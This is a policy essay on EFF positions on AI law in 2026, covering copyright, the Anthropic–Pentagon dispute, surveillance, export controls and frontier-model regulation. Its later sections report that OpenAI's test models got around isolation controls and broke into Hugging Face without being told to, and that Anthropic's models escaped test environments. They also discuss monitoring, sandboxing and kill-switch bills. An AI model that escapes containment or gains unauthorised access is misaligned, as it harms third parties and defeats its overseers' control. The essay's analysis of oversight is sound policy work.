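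The first objection is weaker than it looks, because in 1985 the Supreme Court called market harm the most important element of fair use. The second seems irrelevant, since a general-purpose model can produce romance novels in bulk even if it wasn't trained only on romance novels. The third is much stronger, because if a person reads a hundred thrillers and writes another, the earlier authors have no claim, however many sales they lose.

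The best reply to it is that the person did not make unauthorised copies of the thrillers. A fair use analysis considers how the copying affects the market, and a developer copies the books to build a machine that then competes with them. The music publishers suing Anthropic made a similar argument, calling Claude's output "digital facsimiles" of human work. The EFF answered by citing the videotape recorder, which film studios fought in the 1970s and which did not destroy their industry. The example is a fair warning against panic, but Sony had not copied any films to make its recorders.

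Publishers want permission and payment whether or not courts accept the dilution theory. In the Mosaic case, the AAP's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) says that STM, an association of academic publishers that joined the filing, wants developers to train on its members' works only with "authorization, compensation, and attribution".

### The government sides with OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the litigation that includes the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department's lawyers called training highly transformative and the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". Much like the EFF, they argued that only the largest technology companies could pay for licences, leaving them with an oligopoly. They added that paid licensing would disadvantage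 American developers against foreign ones.

Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, takes a different view of fair use, and the department wrote in a footnote that her view deserved no deference. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing had surprised key agencies.

The statement helps OpenAI, but as Sag noted, the judge is free to ignore it. Ross also cited it to the Third Circuit and lost four weeks later. By then, no appeals court had ruled on training a generative model, and book publishers had filed new suits against Google and Meta that centre on market dilution.

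### Anthropic v. Department of War

In another court, the EFF sided with Anthropic against the government, which was backing the EFF's view of copyright at the time. The Pentagon had used Claude since late 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The Pentagon began to object around September 2025, and demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

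Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, Law&Crime reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", under a law concerning adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The designation barred the government and companies doing business with it from using Claude on government projects.

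The department did not want contractors dictating how it could use what it buys. That is a reasonable contract policy, because elected officials and courts should decide what the military may do, and commanders need tools that a supplier cannot restrict halfway through an operation. It justifies buying from another company, but not treating Anthropic as a saboteur.

The EFF joined briefs for Anthropic in March and June. In the June brief, the EFF made two separate First Amendment claims with three other organisations and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group (FIRE, 2026).

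The groups first argued that Anthropic's design choices are speech. People at Anthropic choose Claude's training data, train the model on a written set of principles and decide what it should refuse to do. The groups compared these choices to editing and relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. On this view, forcing Anthropic to remove safeguards would be like forcing a newspaper to print an article. The argument goes well beyond *Bernstein*, which was about a person publishing source code for others to read.

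The second claim was retaliation: that officials had punished Anthropic for what it had said. The groups had to show that the government would not have acted without that motive, and officials' own statements made this easy. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". In a memo justifying the designation, officials complained that Anthropic had chosen to argue with the department in public. The retaliation claim can rest on Amodei's public statement, which was plainly speech, so it does not depend on whether a model's behaviour is also speech.

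Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, due process and administrative law, but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

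The EFF (2026) acknowledged that Lin did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects the limits a developer sets on the use of its product. She also made a finding that weakens the first claim in this case. The Washington Times reported that she saw the two limits as purely contractual, with Anthropic having no technical means of enforcing them. If so, the Pentagon could have got what it wanted by changing the contract, without making Anthropic alter anything Claude says.

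The open question matters for safety rules because the first claim would apply to them too. A law requiring developers to train models to refuse help with biological weapons would also dictate what a model may output. The groups cited the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who argued that making companies train models on prescribed principles could amount to compelled speech. The groups asked for strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, so the law's survival would depend on how narrowly it was drafted. Rules about protecting model weights from theft would be much easier to defend, because they don't restrict a model's output. Courts could also take the same middle course they took on source code in *Junger*, protecting design choices while upholding well-justified rules.

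It is uncertain how far the EFF would take this argument. The law firm Perkins Coie filed the June brief for five groups, among them the libertarian Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress. Lawyers choose the arguments in an amicus brief to help one side win a particular case, and groups can sign it without agreeing on everything else. So the brief does not show that the EFF thinks safety laws are unconstitutional. But the EFF also made the argument in its own post on the March brief, calling it "a clear constitutional violation" to make a company rewrite its code to remove guardrails (EFF, 2026). The copyright briefs are better evidence of a settled view, because the EFF has made much the same case on its own, alongside libraries, and alongside a trade group.

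The EFF welcomed the August ruling but pointed out that Anthropic might still allow some uses of its products that aid surveillance. It also objected to letting a few powerful people use closed contract negotiations to decide how much privacy Americans have, and called on Congress to pass a law instead. Here the EFF is closer to the Pentagon's complaint than its briefs suggest, since neither the EFF nor the Pentagon wants a supplier's terms of use to be the main limit on what the military does.

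### The suit over visa holders' social media

In October 2025 the EFF and its co-counsel sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in federal court in New York on behalf of the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. The unions allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions it dislikes, such as support for Palestinians, and threatens the people it finds with losing their immigration status. They argue that this violates the First Amendment and the federal law on how agencies make decisions.

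The unions' evidence includes officials' public statements about revoking visas over speech, and surveys in which members reported deleting posts or keeping quiet online. The unions need to establish that fear of monitoring has changed what their members say and do. The surveys help show that harm, but they reveal little about how the software works.

The First Amendment claim does not depend on AI, since punishing people for their opinions would be just as unlawful if officials read every post themselves. AI matters because no agency has enough staff to read everything that millions of visa holders and permanent residents write.

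## Testimony and policy statements on surveillance and frontier models

The EFF's staff can set out general principles more freely in testimony and policy posts than in a letter about a bill or a brief in a lawsuit. But they tend to write these statements in response to events, which makes them a weak guide to which bill the EFF would accept. In 2026, those events included a US export ban on two Anthropic models and a break-in at another company by models that OpenAI was testing.

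### Surveillance at lower cost

On 4 June 2026, Guariglia testified before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The hearing was about frontier models and critical infrastructure, but he started with surveillance. The EFF opposes the use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, and he called this position the baseline for his other recommendations.

Guariglia argued that before smartphones, privacy depended partly on the high cost of watching people. Tracking one person took a lot of work, and investigators could not retrieve a record of past movements. In his spoken remarks, he recalled that surveillance once took hundreds of employees, and even aircraft hangars to store the files. Phones and data brokers, which sell personal information, have made the data cheap to collect, and AI now makes it cheap to analyse.

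He gave the example of a language model inferring that someone attends a mosque from their visits to its website, their engagement with its social media posts, and their phone's location during services. An investigator could always have pieced this together for one suspect, but with AI an agency could do it for millions of people without probable cause, the evidence of a crime that police normally need for a warrant.

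The mosque example is hypothetical. For real cases, Guariglia pointed to China, where the government combines social media monitoring, cameras and face recognition to find dissidents, and to American police centres that merge data, sometimes from hundreds of sources. Neither case shows that US intelligence agencies use language models to work out people's religion. If they did, the public would probably not know, because agencies classify such work and vendors keep their training data and designs confidential.

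Guariglia thinks this secrecy also hides mistakes. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the judge can look them up. But a person wrongly flagged by classified software may never learn of it, and independent auditors cannot examine the system. Officials may also approve its conclusions without checking them, because they lack time or interest.

He asked Congress to immediately pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed 219 to 199 in 2024, would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The NSA uses Section 702 to make companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, and the FBI has searched that data for Americans without a warrant.

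Both are privacy reforms that would make sense without AI. They would limit the data available to any model, so Congress would not have to define AI or keep up with new versions. But even in the mosque example, neither reform would clearly stop an agency from running public posts through a model, because anyone can read those posts, unlike the phone locations and browsing records that brokers can sell. The unions' suit over visa holders' social media concerns this kind of monitoring.

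Guariglia also wanted the government to disclose the software flaws it finds and help fix them. The NSA kept some flaws secret to exploit them for spying, and criminals and foreign states later used the same flaws. AI makes flaws easier to find, so others are more likely to discover any the NSA is hiding, which strengthens the case for fixing flaws quickly instead of keeping them secret. This is the most convincing part of the testimony because it follows directly from what AI has changed.

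### Limits on which models companies may release

Guariglia told Congress that companies must be able to "publicly release new models without the need to ask the government for permission". He called limits on which models they may release "neither appropriate nor necessary", arguing that securing vulnerable government computer systems could effectively reduce the new security risks.

That seems too optimistic. A few pages earlier, he had warned that far too many critical and government systems go a long time without updates, and that some may be impossible to patch at all. An attacker with a new model would not wait for those systems to be fixed. Hardening computers also doesn't stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The hearing was about cybersecurity, so he had little reason to discuss that case, but he made his claim about "AI risks" in general.

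Guariglia was wary even of voluntary testing. A new executive order encouraged companies to submit models to the government for cybersecurity tests 30 days before release. He objected that the order did not stop officials from using their early access to find and hoard flaws, and that companies in favour with the administration might get the best security tools first. Tews (2026) asked in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* whether such a framework could become coercive in practice.

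Data & Society, another group concerned with present harms, took a different view of testing. When the administration announced its plans in May, the institute's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) called government oversight of AI models "long overdue". But the institute objected that laboratory tests of frontier models would not be enough, and it wanted oversight at every stage of development and use.

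### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic initially called its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and limited it to a few partners. In June 2026 it launched Fable, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. The administration then barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic complied by shutting both down for everyone. Tech Policy Press analysed the "recall" on 13 June.

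Five days later, Noble and McSherry (2026) criticized the controls on the EFF's behalf in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. They wrote that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption, and invoked the principle that "code is speech".

The comparison only partly works. Bernstein wanted to publish his code, whereas Anthropic kept its models' weights to itself and sold access, so a foreign customer who lost Fable lost a service. Noble and McSherry's other free speech argument, that people increasingly need these tools to express themselves, fits the facts better. Their objection that officials had imposed the controls "without clear and fair standards" is stronger still. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the encryption rules because they lacked safeguards against arbitrary decisions, though it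 later withdrew that opinion.

They also denied that the models were unusually dangerous. Finding and exploiting software flaws was "hardly a new feat for an LLM", they wrote, and competitors were already closing whatever gap existed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So the EFF was too dismissive about exploiting flaws, though its scepticism about finding them was reasonable.

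It was right that the lead would not last. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test was far harder than the one Mythos had passed.

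This supports the EFF's complaint about unequal treatment but not its reassurance about danger. If several companies can build such models, singling out Anthropic makes little sense, but one could equally conclude that all of them need rules. A seven-month lead also matters, because defenders could use it to fix flaws. The government's fear was more reasonable than the shutdown, which took the models away from those defenders too, as security experts complained in an open letter that the EFF cited.

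Noble and McSherry conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", but did not say which ones. Guariglia had asked for "narrowly tailored regulation" two weeks earlier, so the EFF did not oppose all AI regulation even before the summer's incidents. The ban did not keep such models off the market for long, as Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available in November.

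### Open-weight models

Guariglia made no exception for open-weight models when he defended the right to release models without permission. The EFF's other arguments also support open weights. Publishing weights is closer to what Bernstein did than selling access is, and free models help the researchers and small companies that the EFF worries about in copyright cases. The June shutdown adds a practical reason to support them. Because Anthropic controlled every copy of Fable, one order to the company cut off all the model's users, which no government could have done with a model that people had already downloaded.

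The main objection to open weights starts from the same fact, that nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous or see who is using it. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable sent some requests to a weaker model, but someone running published weights on their own machine could leave out such a safeguard.

Publishing a model well behind the frontier adds little danger, because attackers can already get one as good. The objection is much stronger for models that have a clear lead in hacking or could help with biological weapons, and a general right to release is hardest to defend for these models.

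### The FTC and "accuracy"

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The EFF joined comments opposing it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and should go back to protecting consumers.

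The distinction is sensible. The FTC can punish a company for falsely advertising its chatbot as medically tested without deciding what the chatbot should say. Judging whether a model's answers about politics or history are accurate would give officials influence over those answers. The EFF's objection is consistent with its brief for Anthropic, which treated a developer's choices about a model's behaviour as speech.

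### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, staff were testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

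In *EFF to Lawmakers* on 17 September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) called lawmakers "rightly concerned" about the breaches and urged them to focus on "immediate, demonstrated risks". They argued that stronger sandboxing (isolating a program so that it cannot affect other systems) and better monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. They said new legislation should close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". They were concerned with deployers as well as developers, and with tests and tasks likely to cause harm.

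On 16 November, McKinney and Python (2026) were harsher in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, writing that some of the world's largest technology companies had skipped basic precautions while testing frontier systems connected to the internet. The resulting breaches also reached the Australian healthcare system's website. Because developers were not monitoring the tests properly, they detected most of the incidents only long afterwards.

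The EFF expects developers to isolate dangerous tests, watch them closely and follow established security practice, and it wants lawmakers to deal with companies that take unreasonable risks. Its emphasis has changed since June, when Guariglia relied on the government to harden its own systems, which would not have protected Hugging Face. By September the EFF was putting responsibility on the companies whose models caused the damage and describing what a new law should do.

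The new position is still compatible with EFF's opposition to prior approval, because breaking into another company's servers is not speech and a rule for running tests safely does not restrict who may publish a model.

Others shared the EFF's diagnosis. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. But OpenAI's models got past the controls it had. A sandbox that contains one model may fail with the next, so someone has to keep deciding what good practice is. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology do this by publishing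 standards and best practices for AI agents.

The day after the September post, Governor Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI "kill switch". In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed the order as a chance for dialogue and said the most immediate concerns were "not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" but about harms such as biased automated decisions in employment.

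Two of the four authors, Noble and Hoffman-Andrews, had written about the Hugging Face break-in a day earlier. The models involved had escaped their developer's controls and attacked a company that had no part in the test, even though they were not superintelligent. The incident makes "sci-fi" a less useful label than it was when the EFF used similar language about S.B. 1047 in 2024. The break-in was both a present harm and evidence of how a worse accident might happen.

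### Those who wanted binding rules and a kill switch

Many lawmakers and advocacy groups concluded from the same incident that Congress should regulate frontier models much more directly. Representative Lori Trahan, who had introduced a frontier AI bill with Jay Obernolte, called the incident a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology can pose" in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

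Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

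The sponsors have a reasonable case. An agent that is attacking other people's computers can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to get a court order or negotiate with its developer. But a shutdown order only helps if someone has noticed the attack, and according to McKinney and Python, developers mostly hadn't. It wouldn't stop copies of open-weight models either. The ban on Mythos and Fable also strengthens the EFF's old worry about vague shutdown powers. An administration that had already tried to blacklist Anthropic might use an emergency power against it too, so the bill would need a clear test for an emergency and quick court review.

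Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) focused on voluntary promises, arguing that an industry alliance cannot compel companies to join, set uniform standards, ensure independent evaluation or hold anyone to account after a failure. On 16 September the consumer group joined a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that called for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter also asked Congress to let states set stricter rules. Public Knowledge, which had joined the EFF's brief in the *Ross* copyright case, signed it too, so not all of the EFF's usual allies share its caution about frontier AI rules.

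Public Citizen is right that best practices do little if companies can ignore them. The EFF partly agrees, since it wants legislation against unreasonable risks. Enforcing that standard is the harder problem. It resembles negligence law, under which a victim has to show that a company was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that victims of a frontier model cannot prove this when only the developer has access to the evidence. It proposes strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm however careful they had been. That would solve the problem of proof, but it might also deter people from publishing open-weight models, because they would be liable for uses they could not control.

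Mandatory incident reporting would be a more modest step and would not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know about the technology. Thallam also suggests it, despite sharing the EFF's view of what went wrong. Reporting would also cover failures inside a company. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards against risky internal uses of advanced models as well as rules for public releases.

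White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Representative Eric Burlison pointed out at a House hearing on 2 December that laws against unauthorised access to computers already exist, and asked where they fall short. One likely gap is that the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their models to enter Hugging Face. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, told the hearing that if current law proved too weak, regulators could set a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks from frontier AI. The EFF had asked for something close to this in September. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted mandatory testing, incident reports and independent evaluations.
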